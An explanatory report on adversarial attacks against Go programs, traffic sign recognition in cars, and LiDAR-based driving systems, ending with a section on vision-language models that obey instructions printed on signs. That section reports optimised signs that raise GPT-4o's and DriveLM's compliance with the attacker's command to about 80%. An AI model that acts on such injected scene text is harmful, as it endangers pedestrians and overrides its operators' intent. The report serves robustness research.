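The result was surprising given the theory of self-play. In idealised form, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Researchers knew that practical versions can cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, but some had argued that such cycles become rare among strong players of games like Go.

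Exploitability measures how much more the best possible opponent can win against a player than against a perfect one. If players alternate colours, a perfect player wins at least half of its games against anyone. Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program because the game has about 10^172 positions. A successful attacker gives a lower bound, but a program that resists one attacker may still be highly exploitable by another.

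### What the network gets wrong

The likely cause is the way the network counts liberties. In a 2023 discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, KataGo's developer suggested that the network counts them by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This works in more than 99.9% of positions, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. On a ring of stones, however, the information could travel all the way round and count the same liberties again, making the ring look much safer than it is. The developer was more than 70% confident that the main reason was the combination of a simple local rule and a lack of training examples.

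Measurements inside the network are consistent with a localised fault. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap in the ring. The network's internal signals were fairly similar up to its 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th. Training on ring positions mostly changed those channels. This shows where the network treats rings differently but does not prove that it counts liberties twice.

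In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that people also misjudge rings at first but usually understand them after a short explanation. The network needs many examples covering many variations, and rings rarely occur when KataGo plays against itself.

### Three ways to measure robustness

Go has no equivalent of the ε used for pictures, and every program that plays imperfectly loses to some sequence of moves. Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions instead:

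- A program has human robustness if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a person would not commit.
- It has high training-compute robustness if training an attacker that beats it takes a lot of computing power.
- It has high inference-compute robustness if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by computing more while it plays. For KataGo this means more visits, and for a language model it would mean more reasoning time.

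The definitions can give different results for the same attack. A ring attack that took years of GPU time to discover counts as difficult when measured by training compute, yet a person who reads about it can carry it out the same week. Win rates also mean little without the number of search visits per move, because a defence that fails at 512 visits may hold at 4,096.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers were the first to respond to the cyclic attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This seemed to work, as the original attacker won none of 50 games against a later network at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

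Tseng and colleagues later tested attacks on newer networks, which had trained more than twice as much on such positions, and on two defences of their own. The table shows how often attackers beat each defended program.

| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
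| Same network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, network of May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same network | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic, unchanged | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

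**Hand-made positions.** In tests by Tseng and colleagues, one network trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker. Further training raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The paper's introduction doesn't give the visit count (the amount of search per move) for the 92% figure. The new strategy was so similar to the old one that a person would hardly notice the difference, which suggests that the network had learned the particular rings in its training data rather than rings in general.

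The gift attack, which used about 6% as much computing power as its victim, exploits Go's ban on moves that repeat an earlier board position and involves no ring. The ban exists because players could otherwise capture and recapture forever. In the example in *Beyond the Board* (2024), KataGo makes a pointless move that offers the attacker two stones. The attacker captures them, and KataGo tries to take a stone back, but the move is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had been effectively dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives a map of the moves the rule forbids. The blunder takes only two or three moves, which is probably why more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring attack.

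KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data in February 2024. Three months later, the larger-ring attack beat the resulting network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

Hand-made positions cover only attacks that somebody has already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker against the current victim and training the victim against the new attacker. In each round, 18% of the victim's games were against a frozen attacker, and the rest were self-play to preserve its ordinary skill. The victim quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had just trained on.

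To test the final victim fairly, the researchers also trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the rounds. It started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings, but it still learned a ring attack. After training with less than 5% of the victim's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training no longer helped. The defence did have some effect, because the original attack had improved rapidly against undefended KataGo as visits increased.

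The attacker from the ninth round was more dangerous. It used 26% of the victim's computing power and still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It built on eight earlier rounds of attacker training and also trained for longer than the previous attackers.

All the programs known to lose to the ring attack probably used convolutional networks, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points. A vision transformer can relate any two points on the board within one layer, so it might avoid a mistake that comes from local counting. Tseng and colleagues trained such a network from scratch through self-play. With 32,768 visits it reached the level of top humans, which the project's page *Vision transformer* calls "just shy of superhuman".

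The transformer still lost to rings, including a few games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. It misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, and Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may never see the unusual positions that would expose a bad rule. But their network trained for 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 15,000 for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, and a deeper or better trained transformer might be less vulnerable.

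*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the measured probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% for a purely convolutional network to 23.91% for the mixed one. Because the games were recorded, however, the attacker could not adapt to the new network, and KataGo's first defended networks had also done well against an old attacker.

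### The networks of 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become considerably stronger since these tests. Its training site lists new large networks from March and April 2026, and the analysis service AI Sensei reported in *Transformers are here* in August 2026 that KataGo had released transformer-based networks. None of these announcements includes a test against a newly trained attacker, and no such test seems to have appeared elsewhere.

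The available evidence is indirect. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, work on blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025. In the Go Magic interview, which was online by April 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can combine with different numbers of liberties, eyes of different sizes and fights among three or four groups, and some rare combination will still defeat the network.

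Higher ratings do not establish that KataGo's newer networks resist attack, because the ratings on KataGo's site come from games among its own networks. Such games can miss exploitable weaknesses, as the original cyclic attack showed. AI Sensei reports that the transformer networks misread complicated fights less often, but it is a seller describing ordinary analysis, not play against an attacker. The current networks are probably much harder to beat with any published cyclic attack. It is unknown what resources a new attack on them would require.

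### From Go to broader systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is out of reach in a small, well-defined game with superhuman players, it will probably be harder still in open-ended applications. The argument holds only if Go is an easy case and the failed defences were representative of what defenders could do.

Go has the advantages listed at the start, but in some ways it also makes defence harder. One misjudged group can lose the entire game. The program must move on every turn and cannot refuse or ask a person for help, as an assistant or a factory robot often can. The attacker can also practise against a frozen copy for millions of games, whereas the operator of an online service might notice repeated attacks and change the system. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

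How far the result applies to other systems also depends on the cause of the weakness. If the cause is self-play, the result is less relevant to systems that learn from large collections of human text or driving data, because such data contain more variety than one program's games against itself. If neural networks in general tend to learn rules that are right 99.9% of the time rather than rules that are always right, the result applies more or less directly. The transformer experiment ruled out one explanation but does not distinguish between these two.

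The defences were also fairly modest. KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of practice games to the problem. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so a faster way of finding attacks would allow far more rounds. Researchers have proposed training against a varied population of opponents, and a roughly similar method has worked at scale in the video game StarCraft. Nobody has yet shown that this training removes a top Go program's vulnerability to the ring attack.

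Defenders can also argue that it is enough to make attacks impractical. Each defence made attacks harder to find, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually put KataGo out of attackers' practical reach. This is a reasonable goal when attackers have little to gain. It is less reassuring when others can copy an attack once someone has found it, and people managed to carry out several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand.

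The experiments are strong evidence that AI systems do not become robust simply by becoming more capable. KataGo was already far beyond human level when it lost to a player that amateurs could beat, and years of public use by enthusiasts and professionals had not revealed the weakness. The experiments do not show, however, that Go programs cannot be made robust.

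## Production cars that read traffic signs

Manufacturers do not publish the networks that read signs in production cars, so, unlike the researchers who beat KataGo, an attacker usually has no exact copy to practise against. The attack also has to be a physical object, such as a sticker or a poster, that still works when a camera captures it from a moving vehicle.

A traffic sign recognition system finds signs in the camera image and reads them. In many ordinary cars, it displays the current speed limit or a stop sign on the dashboard. In more automated cars, it can also influence how the car drives. The system often relies on the camera alone because LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, is little help in reading print.

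A hiding attack stops the car from reporting a real sign, so it might miss a stop sign and cross a junction without stopping. An appearing attack makes the car report a sign that is not there. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision. Making the car read a stop sign as a speed limit combines both attacks, because the attacker has to suppress the true reading and produce a false one.

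### Printing a pattern that survives the road

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues described the best-known early attack on road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They tried to make a network read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, using only black and white stickers that people would take for graffiti.

Changes that work in a digital image often fail on the road for mundane reasons. A camera may not pick up a shift of a few brightness steps, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The attacker cannot alter the background either. Eykholt and colleagues built these limits into their search for the pattern δ, which also averages over distance, angle and light, as physical attacks must:

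min over δ of [ λ‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + average over i of L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*) ]

Here y* is the answer the attacker wants, "Speed Limit 45", so a low loss L means the attack is working. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign from a different distance or angle, or in different light, and Tᵢ scales and turns the pattern to fit the sign in that picture. Some of the xᵢ were real photographs, since rotations and brightness changes made on a computer may miss physical effects. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else. The first term keeps the pattern small, λ sets how much that matters, and P(δ) penalises colours that a printer cannot produce.

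With the best stickers, the network read the stop sign as a 45 mph limit from all 15 test positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. Stickers shaped like graffiti words worked from 10 of the 15. The researchers then filmed the sign with a smartphone fixed to a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the network read it as a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It read an unaltered sign correctly every time.

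These figures come from a network that the researchers had trained themselves and could inspect fully. The researchers also cropped each frame around the sign by hand. With partly random crops, the network still misread the sign in 90% of cases, but it gave the attackers' intended answer in about 70%. The margin was sometimes small. From one position, the network's confidence was 37% for the speed limit and 31% for the stop sign.

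A car also has to find the sign in the whole scene, using an object detector. Lu and others soon reported that these stickers did not fool standard detectors, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concluded that such signs did not yet threaten detectors, which are more common in self-driving vehicles than plain classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues responded that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. None of these experiments involved a production car's recognition system.

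### Thirty attacks on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on the commercial systems in four production car models. They tested only hiding attacks, which try to stop a system from detecting a sign, on stop signs and speed limit signs. The attack patterns came from public AI models, so they could fool a car only if they also worked on its own system. The researchers drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park and ran each set-up three times.

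The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack tested. In the other two, they defeated the same car's recognition of stop signs on every run. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6.67% of combinations, whereas the papers that introduced them had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

Zero successes in three drives is weak evidence, because an attack that works on 30% of drives would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. But 28 such results amount to 84 drives without a success, so these attacks are unlikely to work often on these cars. Six successes in six drives against one function are equally hard to attribute to luck, and an attacker targeting that model would care little about the overall average.

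### What a car's memory does to an attack

Ningfei Wang and colleagues propose what they call spatial memorisation as one likely cause of the failures. In three of the four cars, the system kept a detected sign in memory until the car passed the sign's position. This is sensible because a lorry may block the view of a sign that the camera has already read, but it also changes what an attacker has to achieve.

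Suppose the system looks for signs at n moments during the approach, and the attack has a chance pᵢ of fooling it at moment i. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, because a single correct reading puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack needs only one success. If the moments are independent,

chance of hiding the sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

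Over an approach with 20 moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each moment hides it at all 20 on 12% of approaches, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. A false sign with a 10% chance of appearing at each moment appears at least once on 88% of approaches. The table gives the chances for short and long approaches.

| Chance at each moment | Hiding, 5 moments | Hiding, 20 moments | Appearing, 5 moments | Appearing, 20 moments |
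|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a car has 20 moments to read a sign on each approach, an attacker needs a 96.6% chance of success at each moment to hide the sign on half of all approaches, because the attack must work every time. A 3.4% chance is enough to make a false sign appear on half of them, since it only has to appear once.

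Many papers report the share of frames in which an attack works, but the effect on a car depends on how it combines frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote, in which case an attack that works in 84.8% of frames would succeed almost every time. In a car with memory and 20 independent readings, the same attack would hide the stop sign on about 4% of approaches, if the network read the sign correctly in all the other frames. When Ningfei Wang and colleagues scored existing attacks with formulas that account for memory, the scores for hiding and appearing attacks could differ by more than 93 percentage points. According to their project page for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the usual scores for single models can misestimate an attack's success against the whole system by about 50 points.

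Successive moments are not independent, though, because the camera sees the same print in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack above would work on 90% of approaches and the appearing attack on 10%, the same rates as for a single frame. Actual drives probably fall between this case and full independence, so 12% and 88% overstate the difference.

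The chance of success also varies with distance, and a hiding attack is limited most by the distance at which it works least well. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked a German 30 km/h sign with infrared light. In one set-up, a network misread 56% of frames at 20 metres, all of them at 15 metres, 77% at 10 metres and 3% at 5 metres. The average is 59%, but a car that took one independent reading at each distance would miss the true limit all four times on only about 1.4% of approaches.

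On the other hand, a correct reading at 5 metres may come too late to be useful, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a third of a second. The formula for hiding is too strict if the attacker only needs to delay recognition until the car can no longer stop in time.

The car park test probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. At 5 mph a car spends six times as long approaching a sign as it does at 30 mph. If the camera system processes images at a fixed rate, it gets six times as many chances to read the sign correctly.

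A manufacturer could require several detections, such as five out of 20, before the car accepts a sign. The false sign with a 10% chance at each moment would then appear on 4% of approaches instead of 88%. But the hiding attack with a 90% chance at each moment would succeed on 96% of approaches instead of 12%, because it could fail up to four times and still work. Adjusting this threshold moves the risk from one kind of attack to the other. To reduce both, the network has to make fewer errors under attack.

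### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The most successful recent test on production cars used an appearing attack, which is consistent with the memory argument. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that detectors take for road signs and people take for street art or advertisements. The attack, called DiffSign, adjusts the generator's inputs using a loss with two parts. One raises the score that a public detector gives to the target sign. The other keeps the picture close to a description of something else, such as a painted ghost, so that the word "STOP" does not reappear.

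The method exploits a difference between how people and detectors read signs. When the researchers left out the text, only 19% of the people they asked still saw a stop sign, but the detector reported one in 82% of cases. When they left out the shape instead, the detector reported a stop sign in 62% of cases. People apparently rely mostly on the word, while detectors rely more on shape and colour.

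Ma and colleagues then drove cars from two leading brands past their posters, ten times per scenario. A passenger watched the displays, and the driver drove away from the site between runs to clear the car's memory. On 97% of drives, the car reported a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that was not there. In separate outdoor camera tests, the attack worked in 83.3% of frames overall, but the fake stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames at night. The researchers argue that a car with memory could still report the sign on every approach at night, which is consistent with the formula.

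The production cars showed a false sign on a display, but the study does not report that they braked. It tested braking in a simulator, where the vehicle stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten trials. The vehicle never stopped for three older appearing attacks, which also make a car detect a sign that isn't there. It recognised those signs only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

Most of the other recent attacks use light that people cannot see or would not notice. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, put retroreflective patches on signs. These send light back towards its source, so the pattern shows up mainly when the victim's headlights shine on it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses light just beyond the visible range, which many cameras can detect. Kühr and colleagues also used near-infrared light,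 from a small rotating arm of LEDs in front of the sign. An attacker can switch the LEDs on remotely. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses ordinary print instead and puts the pattern along the sign's edge.

| Attack | Production car tested? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, posters | Yes, two brands | False sign on 97% of drives |
| Tsuruoka and colleagues, retroreflective patches | Yes | 60% success on a commercial system while driving |
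| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* | No, separate cameras at 4 to 9 metres | Average success above 90% from almost all positions |
| Kühr and colleagues, rotating infrared display | No, one camera and 12 public models | From 0% to 100% of frames, depending on distance, model and display |
| *The Outline of Deception*, edge patches | No, photographs of A4 prints | Some success across distances and angles on academic classifiers |

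Kühr and colleagues explain that they left out a commercial vehicle because planning and control software differs so much between makers that a result for one car would be weak evidence about others. That is a fair reason to study the network separately, but it means their figures don't show whether any car would miss the sign. Their camera had no infrared filter, and they propose adding one as one defence. The attack fails in bright daylight, when exposures are too short to capture the whole rotating pattern. In a control test with the arm turning but the LEDs off, the networks read almost every frame correctly, which indicates that the light caused the errors rather than the obstruction.

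Ma and colleagues tested three defences against printed patterns, all of which look for suspicious patches in the picture before the detector reads it. The strongest cut the success rate of their attack to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports more promising results for a new training method, but from a very small test. Two printed bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary networks, each given photographs from four distances, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, while networks trained with the new method read it correctly in 12 of 16. The camera was never more than 4.6 metres from the sign, and the researchers left testing against attackers who have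 direct access to the defended network for future work. Neither study offers the kind of guarantee that certified patch defences provide.

### Overstated danger or too little effort

The failures in the car park could mean that published attacks overstated the danger, or that researchers have not attacked closed systems hard enough.

Critics are largely right that the threat from hiding attacks, which keep a car from detecting a sign, was overstated. The early success rates came from networks that the attackers could inspect, and they counted individual video frames rather than whole approaches to a sign. Most of the attacks tested on real cars had no effect. Slightly better stickers would probably not change this much, because a car that stores the signs it detects needs to detect a sign only once, so even a 90% success rate at each moment may not be enough.

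The gap also appears in lane keeping and following distance. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) points out that, in these tasks, only some patches both make the network err and cause unsafe driving.

But low transfer doesn't show that the cars are robust, because Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested them with patterns made for public models. A determined attacker could buy one of the cars and try many patterns on it, or try to reconstruct its network, which Eykholt and colleagues considered feasible. A similar test proved weak in Go, where a defended KataGo network beat the original cyclic attacker every time but lost often once the attacker had trained further.

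The later results also count against any general claim that production systems are safe. DiffSign's posters also came from public models, and they fooled both brands almost every time. Two brands and two kinds of sign are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge. Even so, appearing attacks have now worked on real cars as well as in the laboratory, while the evidence for hiding attacks is still patchy and varies between cars.

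A false speed limit reading is mostly a nuisance if the car only displays it to an attentive driver, but a false reading matters much more if the car brakes by itself. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can also simply cover it with a bag or steal it, but that would affect human drivers too, and somebody would probably notice and report it. An adversarial poster could stay up longer. In a survey of 121 people by Ma and colleagues, only 21% saw the target sign in DiffSign's pictures, although fewer than half thought the pictures looked like something from daily life.

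A better test of hiding attacks would adapt patterns to one production car over many drives at normal speeds, and count how often the car recognised the sign too late to respond.

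## Self-driving systems with LiDAR, several sensors or language models

A car can misread a speed limit sign and still avoid the lorry in front of it, because it detects obstacles separately. Almost all robotaxis (driverless taxis) detect obstacles with LiDAR as well as cameras. The kinds of stickers and posters that fool sign recognition barely affect LiDAR, which measures shape rather than colour. An attacker therefore has to corrupt the laser measurements, find an object that misleads both sensors, or target the software that decides what the car does.

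### What LiDAR measures

A LiDAR sensor sends out a short laser pulse, waits for the echo and converts the delay into a distance:

distance = (speed of light × delay) / 2

The calculation divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds comes from a surface 15 metres away. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to produce a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Software then searches the point cloud for cars and people.

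Many LiDAR sensors cannot distinguish their own echo from another laser's pulse. If an attacker's laser is stronger than the true echo, the sensor calculates the distance from the wrong delay, and the measured point moves closer or further away along the direction of the beam. Injection attacks arrange such points into an obstacle that does not exist, while removal attacks scatter the points of a real obstacle until the software no longer recognises it.

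An attacker who sends each LiDAR pulse back to the car cannot make a fake obstacle appear nearer than the attacking device, because the light has already travelled that far. To make one appear nearer, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire next, which is possible with older sensors because they fire in a fixed pattern.

### From 60 points to 6,000

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo detect a fake obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Their laser covered only 8 degrees of the sensor's horizontal view, and Apollo detected none of the fake walls and shapes they tried at first. A real car at that distance produces about 2,000 LiDAR points, but attackers at the time could place only about 60.

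They therefore attacked the neural network too. Apollo divides the ground around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their maximum height. The network estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. Cao and colleagues had white-box access and searched for an arrangement of a few points that would push these estimates over the threshold. Optimisation alone worked 30% of the time because it often got stuck. Combining it with samples from the whole range of possible arrangements raised the success rate to about 75%.

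The researchers measured what the laser could do on a real sensor but tested the car's decisions in Apollo's simulator, using recorded driving data. The fake obstacle made a moving car brake hard in one scenario and kept a car stuck at a junction in another.

With better equipment, attackers later no longer needed to search for weaknesses in the network. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDAR models with an improved laser device. On the VLP-16, the older sensor used in the 2019 attack, they placed more than 6,000 false points across over 80 degrees, enough to reproduce the full shape of a nearby car. A more robust network would help little against this attack, since the false points can look much like those from a real car.

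Newer sensors are harder to fool in this way. Many of them fire at slightly random times to avoid interference from other LiDARs, so an attacker cannot predict the next pulse. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves a fake point by 15 metres. Sato and colleagues compared injection attacks on seven models and could inject a pattern of their choice only into the VLP-16.

They then calculated how often a fake car would fool different detectors. The table shows the results for one detector design trained on five datasets.

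| Training data | Success with fixed timing | Average success with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

How well random timing protects a detector depends heavily on the detector's training data. Detectors trained on the Lyft and nuScenes data recognised a car from as few as ten points, so even a fake car with badly scattered points fooled them. The position errors in these calculations appear to be about twice as large as the measured timings imply, so random timing may protect less well than the table suggests.

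Other sensors use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send pulses in pairs and accept only echoes with the right gap between them. One such sensor accepted only 113 fake points. But when Sato and colleagues kept only 100 random points of a fake car, the success of injection fell by just 3% on average. Limiting a removal attack to about 100 points cut its success by 63%. A detector that needs few points to recognize a car will find a real one that an attacker has partly erased, but it will also accept a fake one made of few points. Manufacturers face a similar trade-off when they decide how many readings a car needs before it accepts a traffic sign.

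### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

A removal attack can work without precise timing if the attacker's laser fires more often than the sensor does. False pulses can then interfere with every measurement in the targeted area, scattering the points of a real object to random distances. In a stationary test, this attack hid five real cars from an Apollo detector for more than ten seconds.

LiDAR spoofing is harder when the car is moving. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), list eight earlier physical demonstrations, none with a vehicle travelling faster than 5 km/h or a distance of more than 15 metres. For their own test, they rented a private road and placed a tracking laser device beside it. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres from the lane for safety.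 The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device.

The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, without an attack and then under attack at 60 km/h. The AT128 uses pulse fingerprinting, so the researchers attacked it with a more complex method that relies on partial knowledge of the sensor's timing.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon | Hesai AT128 |
|---|---|---|
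| 60–70 m | 24% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% → 100% | 30% → 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% → 100% | 47% → 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% → 96% | 51% → 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% → 85% | 50% → 72% |

The Livox result is alarming because the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely at distances down to about 20 metres, which is what a car travelling at 60 km/h needs to brake, not counting reaction time. The AT128 results are less clear. The attack plainly made a difference beyond 30 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres it apparently made none, since the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without it.

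No software was controlling the car in these runs. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, another open-source system, as it approached an inflatable SUV. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the SUV without the attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h under attack. When they injected a fake wall instead, the vehicle stopped from 15 km/h and stayed still while the attack lasted.

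These tests show that a roadside laser can make a self-driving vehicle crash, though only at walking pace and with an older sensor. The vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network, so the error came from the measurements rather than from anything the software had learned. This makes the attack quite different from an imperceptible change to a picture.

A removal attack leaves many random points, which software could learn to recognise as jamming. Sato and colleagues suggest that the car should then slow down. Stronger fingerprints would also help, but they need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Before publishing, the researchers warned companies that use LiDAR, and they acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own protections.

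Recent attacks also target localisation, the process a car uses to work out its position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims to be the first practical LiDAR spoofing attack on the localisation systems of self-driving vehicles, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) continues this work by injecting points dynamically. A car that miscalculates its position could leave its lane even if it detects every obstacle correctly.

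### Whether a second sensor protects the car

Engineers often propose sensor fusion, which combines the results of several sensors, as a general defence. The chance that a car with a camera and a LiDAR misses an obstacle with both is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera misses)

If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000 cases. Independence is a good approximation for some ordinary faults. Low sun, for example, may blind a camera but has little effect on a LiDAR. If whatever defeats the camera also defeats the LiDAR, the LiDAR misses nearly every obstacle the camera misses, and the benefit of a second sensor disappears.

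Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tried to build an object that would fool both sensors by changing its shape, which moves the LiDAR points and also alters the camera image. A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, and a laser aimed at the LiDAR may not fool the camera. The researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and shifted the corners of its surface mesh, so the perturbation set S contains shapes instead of pixel values.

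To choose the shifts, they needed to know how each one would affect both networks. They wrote a simulation that turned a shape into a matching camera image and point cloud, and replaced the steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations. An optimiser could then follow the gradient through both simulated sensors at once. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

The researchers tested the method on the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware.AI, with white-box access. Their tests ranged from recorded data to printed objects:

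| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three types of object inserted into 100 recorded driving scenes | Over 91% success |
| Object designed for one fusion algorithm, tested on another | About 75% success |
| Printed object, real LiDAR on a vehicle | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed object, camera and LiDAR, miniature set-up | 85–90% success at 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Crashed in all 100 runs, but never with a normal cone |

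The evidence against the independence assumption is strong, but the evidence that a full-sized car would crash is weaker, because the crashes happened in a simulator and the physical test of both sensors was in miniature. The car might also have a separate radar-based emergency brake. Cao and colleagues reply that such systems are unreliable, citing a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

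If an attacker can reach only one sensor, the outcome depends on how the car handles disagreement between sensors. Suppose an attack fools the LiDAR 90% of the time and leaves the camera unaffected. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will still detect a real pedestrian with its camera, but a fake obstacle will make it brake 90% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the fake obstacle has no effect, but the attacker can hide a real pedestrian 90% of the time. Real systems combine the results with more subtle rules or another neural network, but they still have to determine which sensor to rely on when the two disagree.

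Adding more sensors of the same kind may not help much. Sato and colleagues point out that LiDARs on the same car interfere with each other if they scan the same area, so probably only one covers each direction. An attacker could also use several lasers. The researchers consider current sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence, but their crash test is weak evidence for this because the vehicle's obstacle detection used only LiDAR.

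Sensor fusion is still worthwhile because an attacker who wants to hide an obstacle must simultaneously fool sensors that work on different physical principles, and because disagreement between sensors can be a warning. But multiplying the failure rates of the individual sensors is not a sound way to estimate the risk under attack.

### Models that obey signs

Some experimental driving systems and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Engineers hope that these models will handle rare situations better because they can draw on general knowledge. But the models may also treat text in the scene, such as a printed sign, as instructions, which makes them vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

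Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on three tasks:

- In an emergency landing, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, with the attacker's sign on the crowded roof.
- DriveLM, a driving system that answers a series of questions about six camera images, had to decide whether to wait while pedestrians crossed.
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a police car while a decoy car carried the sign.

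A sign's effect could also depend on its colours. In one example, DriveLM ignored a sign telling it to drive on, but obeyed the same text after a slight change of colours. The researchers therefore had a language model propose short commands and improve them using results from tests on the target model. A second search then chose the wording and colours together. The attacker could not see the target model's weights, but could query the model and knew its standing instructions.

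Burbano and colleagues optimised each sign over several images, as Eykholt and colleagues had done with their stickers, and then tested it on new images. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's intended answer on the new images, without and with the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
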